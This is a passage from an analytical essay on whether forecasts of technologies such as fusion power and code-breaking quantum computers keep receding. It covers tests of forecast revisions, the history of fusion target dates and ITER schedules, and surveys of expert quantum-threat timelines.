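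This applies only when repeated forecasts are about the same event, such as arrival by 2040. "Within ten years" refers to a different event each year, and its probability never changes if the hazard is constant.

### When repeated revisions are a warning sign

Economists test forecasters by checking whether one revision predicts the next. If a forecaster who raises her forecast in March tends to raise it again in June, she probably didn't take in all the news in March. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, ran 51 of these tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and in 50 of them revisions tended to continue in the same direction. Earlier work by Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) on about 1,200 revisions suggested that one reason is that forecasters dislike making large, sudden changes, which look inconsistent. Fuhrer, in *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence*, found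 similar under-reaction among individual respondents to three surveys of professionals and households.

Group averages exaggerate forecasters' habit of revising repeatedly in the same direction. Suppose ten forecasters read the same report and each decides to bring a date forward by ten years. If five announce the change in January and five in April, the average moves five years earlier each time, though nobody revised twice. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014) measured this effect in *Information Rigidities*, using 188,639 forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries. A revision of one percentage point in the average forecast predicted a further 0.4 points in the same direction three months later, compared with 0.2 for individual forecasters. These forecasts covered the current year or the next, so the effect may differ in size for technologies decades away. But if a community's date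 moves the same way for several quarters, forecasters who were slow to read the news may explain about as much of the movement as those who revised too cautiously.

Errors are easier to examine in forecasts that have already come due. Gelman (2020), in *People make bad forecasts, then they move on*, cites the US Department of Transportation's repeatedly biased projections, and objects less to the original mistake than to repeating it after the data have refuted it. A single technology that hasn't arrived doesn't provide a series of errors like that.

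Augenblick and Rabin test whether a forecaster's probabilities move too much or too little overall. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability, and uncertainty as π(1 − π), where π is the probability. Uncertainty is therefore greatest at 50 percent and zero at certainty. For a rational forecaster, movement and the reduction in uncertainty must be equal on average. Take the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses, which starts at 25 percent. If the first coin is tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 0.25², or 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50 percent and then goes to zero or 100 percent, and the movement is 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The average of the two is 3/16, the same as the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

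The test can be run without knowing what news the forecaster received or what it meant. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who gave 593,218 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events, and found 20 percent more movement in the probabilities than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Volunteers who moved their probabilities too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half.

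That looks like the opposite of what Nordhaus found. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) suggests a way to reconcile the two results. In its experiments and market data, people over-reacted to weak evidence and under-reacted to strong evidence. If technology forecasters are similar, they will change their forecasts too much after routine announcements and take several revisions to absorb a real breakthrough or failure.

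The movement test doesn't help much with the suspicion behind the joke about fusion, though. In simulations with 100 series of probabilities, it detected forecasters who under-reacted 63 percent of the time, far more often than tests based on successive revisions. But when the simulated forecasters started at 60 percent instead of the correct 50 and then updated perfectly, like an optimist who responds sensibly to every setback, it rejected them only 6 percent of the time, about as often as it would reject faultless forecasters. A simple test for drift rejected them 52 percent of the time. A single series also can't show that someone updates too little, because even rational observers change their probabilities only slightly when they watch a politician who never commits a gaffe.

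Forecasts that give only a date are even harder to check. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could have come from a rational forecaster if we know nothing about how uncertain she was. If she gives a range with each date, we can check whether her revisions were reasonable.

### Only technologies still awaited can recede

Suppose experts in 1960 correctly judge that each of 80 technologies has a constant hazard and a median wait of 20 years. About 40 arrive by 1980, 60 by 2000 and 70 by 2020. The median wait for the other ten is still 20 years, as it was in 1960. Anyone who studies only those ten will find a constant horizon and may wrongly conclude that the experts forecast badly.

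The survivors look worse if the technologies differ in ways nobody could see at the start. Say the median wait is 10 years for half of the 80 and 40 years for the other half, and the experts can't tell which is which. A sound forecast for each is about 19 years, and about half of the group arrives by then. After 40 years, two or three of the easy ones and about 20 of the hard ones remain. Nearly everything still on the list was harder than its original forecast implied, even though the forecasts were unbiased for the group.

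The joke exists because fusion, code-breaking quantum computers and AGI haven't arrived. Sevilla and Erdil, discussing records of past pandemics, point out that an observation is no evidence if the way the data is collected guarantees it. Picking technologies because they are overdue guarantees overdue forecasts, so these three can't show that technology forecasters in general are too optimistic. To test that, a researcher would have to start with everything forecasters predicted in some past year and follow all of it, including whatever arrived early. The long wait for fusion is still evidence about fusion, and its forecasters should have been lowering their estimates of the hazard as the decades passed.

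## The fusion record: published forecasts, official plans and company dates

Homi Bhabha's 1955 prediction of fusion power was vaguer than most retellings of it. According to Gateway House, an Indian think tank, he told the Geneva conference that "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" within two decades. TIME's *The Atomic Future* reported this as a forecast of useful electric power by 1975, and added that Bhabha thought he was being conservative. The IAEA, the United Nations' atomic energy agency, has since argued that he was in some sense right, because within 20 years physicists had confined a hot plasma in tokamaks and detected neutrons from it. That reading is generous, since Bhabha also said the discovery would solve the world's energy problems forever, and those experiments did not. Depending on what he meant by "a method", his prediction either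 came true by 1975 or is more than 50 years overdue.

Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, was at the same conference. He told reporters that the problem was "unprecedented in difficulty" and that he couldn't predict when anyone would solve it, according to the newspaper report *Harnessing H-Power*. Because Strauss gave no date, a chart of forecasts from the 1950s will include Bhabha but not him.

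Another early forecast attributed to fusion was about nuclear power in general. Shubov (2021), in *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications*, cites a 1960 report for the claim that Europe should have about 250 fusion plants within 20 years. The figure comes from the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), whose *Troisième rapport général sur l'activité de la Communauté* (1960) calls for the equivalent of more than 250 units of 150 megawatts over 20 years. These were to be nuclear power stations in general, which in 1960 meant fission. Fusion appears in the report only as research, such as a three-year contract for plasma physics in France. The 250 units would total 37.5 million kilowatts, close to the nuclear capacity given in the title of a press notice from the following month, the European Community Information Service's *Hirsch forecasts Europe's nuclear power capacity at 40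 million eKW by 1980* (1960). The mistaken version fits the joke because it puts fusion 20 years away in 1960.

### The 1976 plan and its five dates

In 1971, Post predicted that the first applications of fusion power could come in the 1980s, provided that research budgets and engineering spending both grew.

Five years later, the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration worked out a condition of this kind in detail. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) contains five schedules, called Logics, each with its own budget. The costs below are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 until the demonstration reactor starts up.

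| Schedule | Pace | Demonstration reactor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at whatever level of funding is available | Perhaps never | No total |
| Logic II | Moderate growth, with new projects waiting for money | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

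A slower schedule doesn't save money in this plan, because the laboratories cost money to run every year. Operations would cost $10.1 billion under Logic II and $8.3 billion under the faster Logic IV. Logic V costs more than the others mainly because it roughly doubles the spending on new machines.

Under Logic III, the planners' reference case, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton would start in mid-1981, an experimental reactor producing net electricity would follow in the early 1990s, and the demonstration reactor would run in 1998. Both funding and physics results could upset this schedule. A review in 1979 would grade the tokamak's results as good, fair or poor. If the reviewers waited four years, until 1983, to choose the next machine, the demonstration reactor would be delayed by six years, to 2004.

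To turn a set of dates like this into a forecast with a median, a forecaster also has to estimate how likely each budget is. Anyone who gave Logic III and the two faster schedules a combined chance of less than 50% should have put the median at 2005 or later, even if they trusted every number in the plan. People who quote 1998 as a date that fusion missed haven't accounted for how likely each budget was.

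### Did fusion slip because the money never came?

American fusion research received $316 million in 1977, according to IFP, slightly more than the $304 million in the reference case. Prices then rose faster than the budget. Funding peaked in 1984 at $468.5 million, which was worth just under $300 million in 1978 dollars. The reference case had about $650 million for that year. Funding later fell below even the level of Logic I, nicknamed "fusion never". For the budgets Congress passed, the 1976 forecast was that a practical reactor might never be built, and none has been built so far.

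However, a shortage of money can account for a date slope of at most 1. Suppose a program needs a fixed amount of work and gets a fraction *f* of its planned budget each year, and every new plan is based on full funding from then on. Each year the program does *f* years' worth of planned work, so the horizon shrinks by *f* years and the date slope is 1 − *f*. With no money at all, the slope is 1. But the official American date moved from 1998 in the 1976 plan to 2020 in its 1990 successor, a slip of 22 years in 14, or a slope of about 1.6.

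*A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (1990), by leaders of five American fusion centers, put the total cost of the 1976 program, including earlier spending, at $36 billion in 1990 dollars. It put the cost of its own program at $29 billion, lower partly because the planners expected other countries to share the work. The United States had already spent about $11 billion, which left $18 billion. The planners asked for about $600 million a year, which would cover that amount in 30 years, and their target date was 30 years away. The 1976 reference case had averaged about $740 million a year in 1978 dollars, or nearly $1.5 billion in 1990 dollars. The planners had therefore stopped expecting Congress to pay for the remaining work quickly, though they didn't think it had become more expensive.

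By the planners' figures, funding explains most of the change in the official date between 1976 and 1990. Full funding might still not have produced a reactor in 1998. The cost estimates came from people who were asking for the money, and there are several reasons to doubt them.

One piece of evidence against the funding defense comes from the 1970s, when budgets did grow. American spending rose about tenfold between 1971 and 1977, or sevenfold after inflation. This was the growth Post had asked for, but the official reference date in the middle of the boom was 1998, a decade or more after the date Post had forecast. The comparison is rough, because Post called himself an optimist and his "first applications" may be an easier milestone than a demonstration reactor.

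The machines that did get built also missed their targets. Princeton's test reactor first produced a plasma in 1982, about a year late. Its designers meant it to release as much fusion energy as the heating put in, but when it set a power record in 1994 it released only about 30 percent as much. The National Ignition Facility was due in 2002 at a cost of $2.1 billion. It opened in 2009, cost $4 billion, and didn't achieve ignition until 2022. The 1976 reference date was based on a tokamak, but in 1985 Robert Hirsch, who had started the planning exercise that produced the five Logics, said that the tokamak was probably an impractical design for a power plant.

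Budgets also depend partly on results. Falling oil prices were a major reason for the 1980s cuts, but IFP notes that governments had by then spent hundreds of millions of dollars with seemingly little progress. If slow progress in physics led to low budgets, it is misleading to treat those budgets as an outside cause of the delay.

Some versions of the defense can't be tested. Shubov thinks that with at least $30 billion a year since 1980, a fusion revolution would probably have begun by the turn of the century. Even after adjusting for inflation, that would pay for all of Logic III about every two years. No government has come close to spending that much, so there is no record to check the claim against.

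### Forty-five articles, 1986 to 2022

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the joke against the wider literature on fusion. They searched Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar for work on fusion containing phrases such as "years away" and "how many years", followed up references, and read the full texts. This gave them 45 articles, reports, books and editorials. For each, they recorded the number of years and whether it referred to a demonstration plant or a commercial plant, judging from the context if the writer didn't say. They used the midpoint of any range. They acknowledge that the search wasn't systematic and probably missed some forecasts.

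They then fitted straight lines to the horizons. The demonstration horizon shrank by 0.25 years per calendar year and the commercial horizon by 0.43, so the date slopes are 0.75 and 0.57. One sentence in the article swaps the figures for the two milestones, but the results table has them right, and refitting the demonstration forecasts gives the same result as the table. Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is wrong, "technically speaking".

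The straight lines don't support a conclusion that strong. The forecasts are so scattered that the lines explain only 7 or 8 percent of the variation. If the horizons had been constant, chance alone would produce a slope at least this far from zero about 21 percent of the time for the demonstration horizon and 17 percent for the commercial one. Researchers usually want less than 5 percent before they rule out chance. The 95 percent interval for the demonstration date slope runs from about 0.35 to 1.15, which includes 1, the slope the joke implies.

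The demonstration result also depends heavily on one remark in a 1989 report, "Fusion energy was 10 or 20 years away", which is the only demonstration forecast in the collection from before 2000. The past tense suggests that the writer may have been describing what people used to think. Without this remark, the date slope falls from 0.75 to about 0.43, and the probability of a result like this under a constant horizon drops to about 2 percent. So the collection gives fair evidence that the horizon for a demonstration plant has been shrinking since 2000, but hardly any evidence about earlier years.

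Takeda and colleagues also fitted curves, which match the forecasts much better. The demonstration curve explains 34 percent of the variation and the commercial curve 45 percent, and chance would rarely produce fits this good (p = 0.017 and 0.004). The demonstration horizon peaks at 29.2 years in 2006, and the commercial horizon at 53 years in 2001. Converting the demonstration curve into dates gives the following.

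| Year | Fitted horizon | Forecast date | Date slope over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 | |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 | 1.9 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 | 0.95 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 | 0 |

In the 1990s the forecast date moved later by nearly two years for each year that passed, though only two remarks support that part of the curve. In the 2000s the horizon was almost constant, as in the joke. After 2012 the date stopped moving, so the horizon shrank by ten years. The demonstration curve gives no evidence that people came to expect fusion at an earlier date than before.

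### Jokes counted as forecasts

Many of the 45 sources aren't forecasts. Of the 26 entries for commercial plants, 11 are versions of the joke that fusion is always decades away, or complaints about it. A 2011 book meant to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away counts as a forecast of 50 years, as does a 2003 remark that fusion had been 50 years away since the writer was a boy. Takeda co-wrote one of the sources, a 2018 chapter that mentions the "longstanding quip" about 30 years. The 1986 entry says that commercial fusion "always seems to be" 25 to 30 years off. It appears to come from the same conference panel as Gizmodo's quotation, which made the figure look like a forecast.

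Takeda and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a writer who repeats the joke can pick 30, 40 or 50 years, so the number probably reflects what the writer expects. They may be partly right, since the usual number in their collection fell from 50 around 2000 to 30 around 2020. But a writer may just as easily be repeating the version everyone else was using. The jokes didn't create the appearance of progress, since leaving out all 11 lowers the commercial date slope from 0.57 to about 0.4, although the slope is then even less certain because only 15 forecasts remain.

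Several other entries are lower bounds, such as "at least 50 years", which the researchers treated as best guesses. One demonstration forecast, for 2035, is actually for a burning plasma, which is heated mostly by its own fusion and would not put electricity on a grid. A 2005 history of the American program appears twice among the commercial forecasts, once as 50 years and once as 70, apparently because of two readings of the same sentence. Its 2025 target for a demonstration plant is also coded as a forecast of 20 years, but the American program had given up that target in 1996, so the historian may only have been recalling it.

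### A pessimistic reading

In *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026) took forecasts made between 1986 and 2025 from earlier compilations and plotted each forecast's expected date against the year it was made. They fitted separate straight lines for demonstration and commercial plants, and shaded the area more than 60 years ahead as "shot-in-the-dark" guesses. They conclude that a conventional magnetic fusion reactor won't be available in the foreseeable future.

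Slopes like those Takeda and colleagues found can support both this reading and theirs, although the two sound like opposites. In the 2023 study, the line for a demonstration plant gives a horizon of about 21 years in 2022, shrinking by a quarter of a year annually. If that continued, the wait would be 21/0.25, or 84 years, and the plant would arrive in about 2105. The horizon is getting shorter, as Takeda and colleagues say, but too slowly to matter to anyone now working on fusion.

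Neither date is very reliable. The same calculation for commercial plants gives about 2100, five years before the first demonstration plant, though the demonstration should come first. The slope is also so uncertain that the demonstration plant could come at any time from about 2050, or never.

Rafelski and Steinmetz are not neutral, either. They prefer other approaches, including fuels that release few neutrons, and they blame the international ITER project for tying up money and scientists that newer ideas could have used. In their view, the money came but went to the wrong machine, which is almost the reverse of the funding defense. They also say they would be surprised if no reactor unrelated to ITER were running before 2039, a horizon of less than 13 years and shorter than all but two in the 2023 study.

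### ITER and the government plants

ITER's schedule is the closest thing in fusion to the joke taken literally.

| Year of the schedule | ITER due | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2008 | 11 years |
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 years |
| 2024 | 2035 | 11 years |

The first two rows are the dates IFP gives as of the design's completion in 1997 and the start of construction in 2006, and the third is its own estimate as of July 2024. The projected date moved 27 years later between 1997 and 2024, a slope of exactly 1. By September 2026, ITER's schedule ran to 2039, according to Rafelski and Steinmetz.

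The dates don't all refer to the same thing, though. In 1997 the partners planned a machine producing 1,500 megawatts of fusion power for $10 billion. The United States left in 1998, and the remaining partners redesigned it to produce 500 megawatts for about half the price. The 2016 date was for switching on the smaller machine, while 2035 was the earliest date for a burning plasma, a later milestone. The slope would be lower if every date were for the first switch-on. But the record is still bad for a project whose design, site and budget the partners had settled by 2006. ITER also won't generate electricity, even when it works.

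The American dates for a demonstration plant slipped at a similar rate.

| Year | Source of the date | Plant due | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Logic III | 1998 | 22 years |
| 1980 | Act of Congress | 2000 | 20 years |
| 1990 | Plan by the fusion centers | 2020 | 30 years |
| 2021 | National Academies | 2040 | 19 years |

Congress never funded the plant called for in its 1980 act. After 1990 the official date slipped again, to about 2025, and in 1996 the program dropped that date because it could not get the necessary budget increases. Over the 45 years from 1976 to 2021, the official date moved 42 years later, a slope of 0.93, so the horizon shrank by three years.

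This comparison may make the later planners' forecast look better than it was, because their goal was less ambitious. The 1976 demonstration reactor was meant to lead directly to commercial reactors, while the National Academies proposed a pilot plant. The experimental reactor that the 1976 planners expected to produce net electricity in the early 1990s might be a closer match. The slope measured from 1991 is about 1.1.

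European target dates have slipped less, over a much shorter period. A 2012 roadmap aimed for fusion electricity by 2050. In 2019 the head of the European program expected the demonstration plant to start in the 2050s, a slip of zero to nine years. Britain's STEP plant was due by 2040 as of 2022, and researchers in Japan thought a fusion generator should be feasible there no later than the 2050s. It is too early to tell whether these targets will hold.

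### Companies and other newcomers

Private companies give much earlier dates. In a 2022 industry survey, three-quarters of companies expected to generate fusion power during the 2030s. In 2021, one company planned to start up a machine in 2025 and to have reactors for sale by the early 2030s. IFP counted 43 fusion companies in 2023, most of them a few years old. By July 2024, none had got as much energy out of a plasma as it put in. The companies had raised a total of $6.2 billion, two-thirds of it in the previous several years.

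Company dates are usually targets. A firm raising money has good reason to announce the earliest date it can defend, and few investors would welcome a median estimate that allowed for every likely delay. Announced dates also vary widely. The International Energy Agency's chart *Announced start years for electricity-generating fusion plants, 2025-2055* (2026), updated in February 2026, covers three decades.

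Most of these dates are still in the future, but the date of one optimistic forecast from the same period has arrived. According to a 2016 article in a fusion journal, commercial fusion electricity was probably still 10 years away, but there is none now, at the end of 2026.

Outside forecasters seem to expect a longer wait. Metaculus' *When will a private fusion company first report a yearly profit?* (2020) has drawn answers from 76 people, and in November 2025 its estimate was July 2047, nearly 22 years away. A firm could sell electricity for years before making a profit, so this estimate doesn't directly contradict the companies' dates. But if the first commercial plants opened in the early 2030s, it would imply about 15 years of losses.

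The new companies account for only a little of the shortening in fusion's horizon in the 2023 study. The eight demonstration forecasts from 2004 to 2012 average 29 years, and the twelve from 2019 to 2022 average 20. Only two of those twelve are company dates, and leaving them out raises the recent average to 21 years.

Much of the drop in the average comes from new government projects. The recent group includes the American pilot plant and STEP, both due around 2040, which are not in the earlier group. Adding projects like these can lower the average even if nobody changes their forecast.

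Few people in the collection forecast the same milestone more than once, and there is little sign that those who did brought their dates forward. In 2005 McCracken and Stott wrote in a book on fusion that a power plant could be supplying the grid within 30 years. The 2012 edition has almost the same sentence, which moves the date from 2035 to 2042 and gives a slope of 1, perhaps because nobody revised the passage. Gerald Kulcinski, an American fusion engineer, thought in 1998 that a commercially acceptable product was at least 50 years away, which meant 2048 at the earliest. In 2003 he and his colleagues wrote of estimates around the middle of the century, so the date barely moved.

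Even the average forecast date moved later. A 29-year horizon counted from the middle of the earlier group gives about 2037, and a 20-year horizon counted from the middle of the recent group gives about 2040 or 2041. The date slipped by nearly four years in 13, a slope of about 0.3 years per year. Fusion's horizon has shortened mainly because forecast dates have slipped more slowly than they used to, and partly because new projects started with earlier dates.

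## The quantum computing record: from loose promises to yearly expert surveys

The early record contains far fewer dated forecasts for code-breaking quantum computers than for fusion. In 1996, two years after Shor published his factoring method, the physicists Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond argued in *Physics Today* that a large quantum computer would be an experimenter's nightmare, but they didn't say when anyone might build one. A roadmap sponsored by American government funders in the early 2000s set goals for error correction in 2007 and 2012 but gave no date for breaking a code.

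The best-known complaint about a constant horizon came from Mikhail Dyakonov, a physicist at the University of Montpellier. In a 2018 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, he wrote that optimists expected useful quantum computers in 5 to 10 years and more cautious experts in 20 to 30, and that people had been making similar predictions for 20 years. He made the remark in passing and didn't list the earlier predictions. His ranges are wide enough to fit a fixed date, since a machine due in 2028 was 30 years away in 1998 and 10 years away in 2018.

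### Dates from 2014 to 2020

A few people gave dates for code-breaking. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein wrote in January 2025 that his median for the first public demonstration of a quantum attack had always been 2032. He said he had bet on it publicly at even odds in 2014, 2017 and 2023, in a mailing-list thread titled *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"* (Bashiri, 2025).

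In 2015 Michele Mosca, a professor at the University of Waterloo, put the chance that someone would break RSA-2048 at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. In a 2018 press release from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Bruno Huttner, who worked for a company selling quantum-safe products, said a useful code-breaking machine could be expected within 10 to 15 years. RAND's *Future Quantum Computers May Pose Threat to Today's Most-Secure Communications* (2020) gives an estimate of 12 to 15 years.

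| Year | Forecaster | Date given | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Bernstein | 2032 (even odds) | 18 years |
| 2015 | Mosca | 2031 (even odds) | 16 years |
| 2018 | Huttner | 2028 to 2033 | 10 to 15 years |
| 2020 | RAND | 2032 to 2035 | 12 to 15 years |

These dates barely recede. The middle of RAND's range is less than two years later than Bernstein's 2032, although the two forecasts were made six years apart, which gives a date slope of about 0.3. But four quotations from four different forecasters are weak evidence, and RAND's researchers wrote only that such machines "could be available" by then, which is not a median. So no series for the years before 2019 shows a constant horizon or is good enough to rule one out.

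Bernstein says he did check his forecast, and kept the same date because progress in qubits, error correction and algorithms matched the trends he had expected. If his probabilities in 2014 formed a bell curve around 2032 with a standard deviation of five years, eleven years without a machine would by themselves have moved the median only about six months later.

Mosca's odds can be updated in the same way. As of the end of 2026, there is no public sign of a machine that can break RSA-2048, an outcome he gave six chances in seven. This lowers the chance of such a machine by 2031 from 50 percent to (1/2 − 1/7)/(6/7), or 42 percent. If the hazard rate after 2031 stays at the level his odds imply for 2027 to 2031, his median moves to the middle of 2033.

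### An extrapolation from hardware

In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, Sevilla and Riedel (2020) tried to base forecasts on a trend rather than on opinion. They wanted to test confident media claims against the hardware people had built. The most thorough earlier assessment they knew of, by the US National Academies, had found that RSA-2048 would be safe for roughly the next decade.

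They collected the number of physical qubits and the error rate of each machine built so far, and combined the two into an index, the generalized logical qubit. It estimates how many reliable qubits a machine could support after error correction, and it can be a fraction, because no machine at the time could support even one. The index is

N_L = N_P × [4 log(√10 p/p_L) / log(p_th/p) + 1]⁻²

where N_P is the number of physical qubits, p is the error rate of operations on two qubits, p_th is the threshold of about 1 percent below which error correction works, and p_L is the tolerable error rate for a logical qubit, 10⁻¹⁸. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, the bracket equals 63, so each logical qubit takes 63², or 3,969, physical ones. Sevilla and Riedel set the requirement for breaking RSA-2048 at 4,100 logical qubits, which comes to about 16 million physical qubits. With an error rate of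 0.5 percent, the machine would need about 190 million.

Sevilla and Riedel extended the trend and found less than a 5 percent chance of a machine that could break RSA-2048 before 2039. That makes 2039 closer to an earliest plausible date than to a median forecast. They thought even this date was on the early side, because they used the best reported numbers, ignored how the qubits were connected, and assumed that exponential progress would continue.

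The extrapolation conflicts badly with what experts were saying. *Assessing the Benefits and Risks of Quantum Computers* (2024) compares the result with a 2022 survey, which it reads as giving a 50 percent chance by 2037. They differ partly because the trend line covers only hardware. It assumes a fixed requirement of 4,100 logical qubits and one method of error correction, but researchers have since cut their estimates of the physical qubits needed from about 20 million to under 100,000. If the task gets easier, an extrapolation that predicts hardware progress correctly can still give a date that is much too late.

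### What the yearly survey measures

Since 2019, Mosca and his colleague Marco Piani have surveyed quantum computing experts every year for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organization that studies risk in finance. They invite people from a list of more than a hundred and try to keep the original 2019 group in the survey. Most respondents work at universities, and some work at companies or research centers.

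The main question in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) is still how likely it is that someone will build a CRQC, defined as usual as a quantum computer that can break RSA-2048 within 24 hours. Each expert answers for five periods, ending 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years ahead. Because the question is about building the machine, one built in secret would count.

The experts pick one of seven bands: under 1 percent, 1 to 5, 5 to 30, 30 to 70, 70 to 95, 95 to 99, or over 99. Mosca and Piani then calculate a "pessimistic" average using the bottom of each expert's band and an "optimistic" average using the top. An expert who picks 30 to 70 percent counts as 30 percent in the pessimistic average and 70 percent in the optimistic one.

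The published range therefore mostly reflects the width of the bands. It is not a margin of error or a measure of how much the experts disagree. In the 2025 edition, seven of the 26 experts chose the middle band for the ten-year question, and their answers account for about half of the gap between the cautious estimate of 28 percent and the optimistic estimate of 49 percent.

The table below starts with the 2022 edition. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from the counts of answers in the 2022, 2023 and 2024 editions of the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report*. The 2025 figures come from Mosca and Piani's summary in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, which has no five-year figure.

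| Edition | Experts | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 15 years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | 1–6% | 10–27% | 31–55% | 2040–2036 |
| 2023 | 37 | 4–11% | 17–31% | 33–54% | 2042–2037 |
| 2024 | 32 | 5–14% | 19–34% | 39–62% | 2042–2037 |
| 2025 | 26 | – | 28–49% | 51–70% | 2040–2035 |

Each range runs from the cautious reading to the optimistic one, so the later median date comes first.

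### From probabilities to dates

In the optimistic reading for 2025, the average probability rises from 49 percent at ten years to 70 percent at fifteen. Linear interpolation gives a median of 10 + 5 × (50 − 49)/(70 − 49) = 10.2 years, or 2035. In the cautious reading, the average rises from 28 to 51 percent over the same interval, which gives a median of 10 + 5 × 22/23 = 14.8 years, or 2040. In the cautious reading of the earlier editions, the average passes 50 percent between fifteen and twenty years.

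Between 2022 and 2025, the optimistic median date moved about 0.9 years earlier and the cautious one about 0.7 years earlier, so the date slope is between −0.2 and −0.3. The horizon shrank by nearly four years over those three years.

That slope is uncertain because the panels are small and the experts' answers differ widely. If the panels were random samples, each median could be off by two or three years, and the slope could be anywhere from about −1.3 to 0.9, which only just excludes a constant horizon. The median also moved unevenly. It became about half a year later between 2022 and 2024, then more than a year earlier in the 2025 edition, using the middle of each band.

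Using only the ten-year figures would give a much more dramatic result. Assuming a constant hazard, the optimistic 27 percent in 2022 converts to a median wait of 22 years, or 2044, and the 49 percent in 2025 converts to 10.3 years, or 2035, for a date slope of −2.9. In the cautious reading, the median falls from 2085 to 2046, and the slope would be about −13. But both 2022 medians are later than the experts' other answers that year implied, because even their cautious answers put the chance within 20 years at 59 percent.

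The ten-year figure, which is usually the headline, rose by 22 points between the 2022 and 2025 surveys, mostly because the end of the window moved from 2032 to 2035. A straight line between the 2022 experts' ten-year and fifteen-year answers already gives about 44 percent for 2035 in the optimistic reading. That accounts for about 17 of the 22 points, and only the other five or so came from experts becoming more hopeful.

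### The dip after 2019

The series looks different if it starts in 2019. Sevilla and Riedel report that 22.7 percent of the experts in that year's survey thought a CRQC likely by about 2030, and 50 percent thought so by about 2035. These shares match 5 and 11 people out of 22. "Likely" here means a probability in the bands above 70 percent, and the same shares can be calculated for the later editions.

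| Edition | Call it likely within 10 years | Within 15 years | Year by which half call it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 23% | 50% | 2034 |
| 2022 | 5% | 28% | 2040 |
| 2023 | 16% | 27% | 2042 |
| 2024 | 16% | 34% | 2042 |
| 2025 | 23% | 58% | 2039 |

The ten-year share was almost the same in 2025 as in 2019. Over those six years, the date by which a CRQC is likely, according to half of the experts, moved about five years later, a slope of 0.8. With panels of 22 and 26 people, the true slope could be anywhere from 0 to 1.6. But the central estimate is close to the slope of 1 that the joke implies, and people who quote only the rise since 2022 are measuring from a low point.

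The forecast in the 2021 edition is harder to determine. Inside Quantum Technology, a trade outlet, interpreted it as an average of fifteen years, which would mean 2036. The 2022 report describes the 2021 answers as possibly "extra optimistic".

According to Ivezic (2026), in a review also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani attribute the dip to experts recalibrating after the pandemic, when venture capital was tight and some research programs had paused. They don't think it shows that quantum computing slowed down. The 2023 report offers some support for this explanation, since several experts wrote that they had become more pessimistic, and some of the reasons were economic or political. But one long-standing respondent gave a technical reason, expecting the leading type of qubit to run into trouble with scaling very soon.

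A few respondents had constant horizons. One wrote in 2023 that giving about the same probabilities every year since 2019 had pushed the date back, and added, "This is intentional." That person is forecasting as if the hazard rate were constant. Another wrote in 2022 that in 20 years someone would either have built the machine or have found out what prevents it. The 2024 report has a nearly identical comment, presumably from the same person, but with "approximately 20–25 years", which moves the deadline from 2042 to between 2044 and 2049.

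### Who answers, and who asks

The panel has shrunk every year since 2021, when the Global Risk Institute counted 47 experts. Ivezic, who runs a quantum-security consultancy, objects that with 26 people a shift of two or three between bands could produce headline-grabbing changes. The arithmetic doesn't quite bear this out. An expert who moves from the "unlikely" band to the middle one adds 40/26, or about 1.5 points, to the optimistic average. Three of them add less than 5 points, and the average rose by 15 between 2024 and 2025. (Ivezic also has the cautious figure doubling from 14 percent. The 2024 report has 19.)

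Departures could matter more. If the six most skeptical people in 2024 had dropped out and the other 26 had repeated their answers, the optimistic ten-year average would have risen from 34 to 42 percent and the cautious one from 19 to 23 percent. That would explain about half of the rise in each average. This is the worst case for departures alone, but new people may also have joined and could have pushed the averages up further.

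The best check is to follow the same people across surveys. Twenty experts had answered every survey through 2022, 18 through 2023 and 14 through 2024. Mosca and Piani compared answers by calendar year, so a 2019 forecast for ten years ahead was matched with a 2024 forecast for five years ahead, both being for 2029. They found the answers roughly consistent from one survey to the next, and more so for the stable group than for the whole panel. That suggests that the date slope was nearer 0 than 1 for people who kept answering, and that part of the apparent slippage in 2022 and 2023 came from changes in the panel. However, the 14 people who answered all six years may not be typical, and they may remember their previous answers.

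The broad bands also add noise. Mosca and Piani acknowledge that someone whose real estimate is around 30 percent might pick "unlikely" one year and "about 50 percent" the next without changing their mind. The bands are narrow at the extremes because the reports are for risk managers, for whom a change from under 1 percent to 4 percent matters more than one from 30 to 35. Narrow bands in the middle would have been better for estimating a median.

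Mosca and Piani both work for evolutionQ, which Mosca co-founded and which sells products and services to protect against quantum attacks. The 2024 report discloses this. The company benefits when customers believe that a quantum computer capable of such attacks is coming soon, and the choice of headline figures fits that incentive. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) gives the optimistic averages for five and ten years in its executive summary, but gives the cautious average only for fifteen years, when it is already large.

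I would expect this to affect the presentation more than the data.

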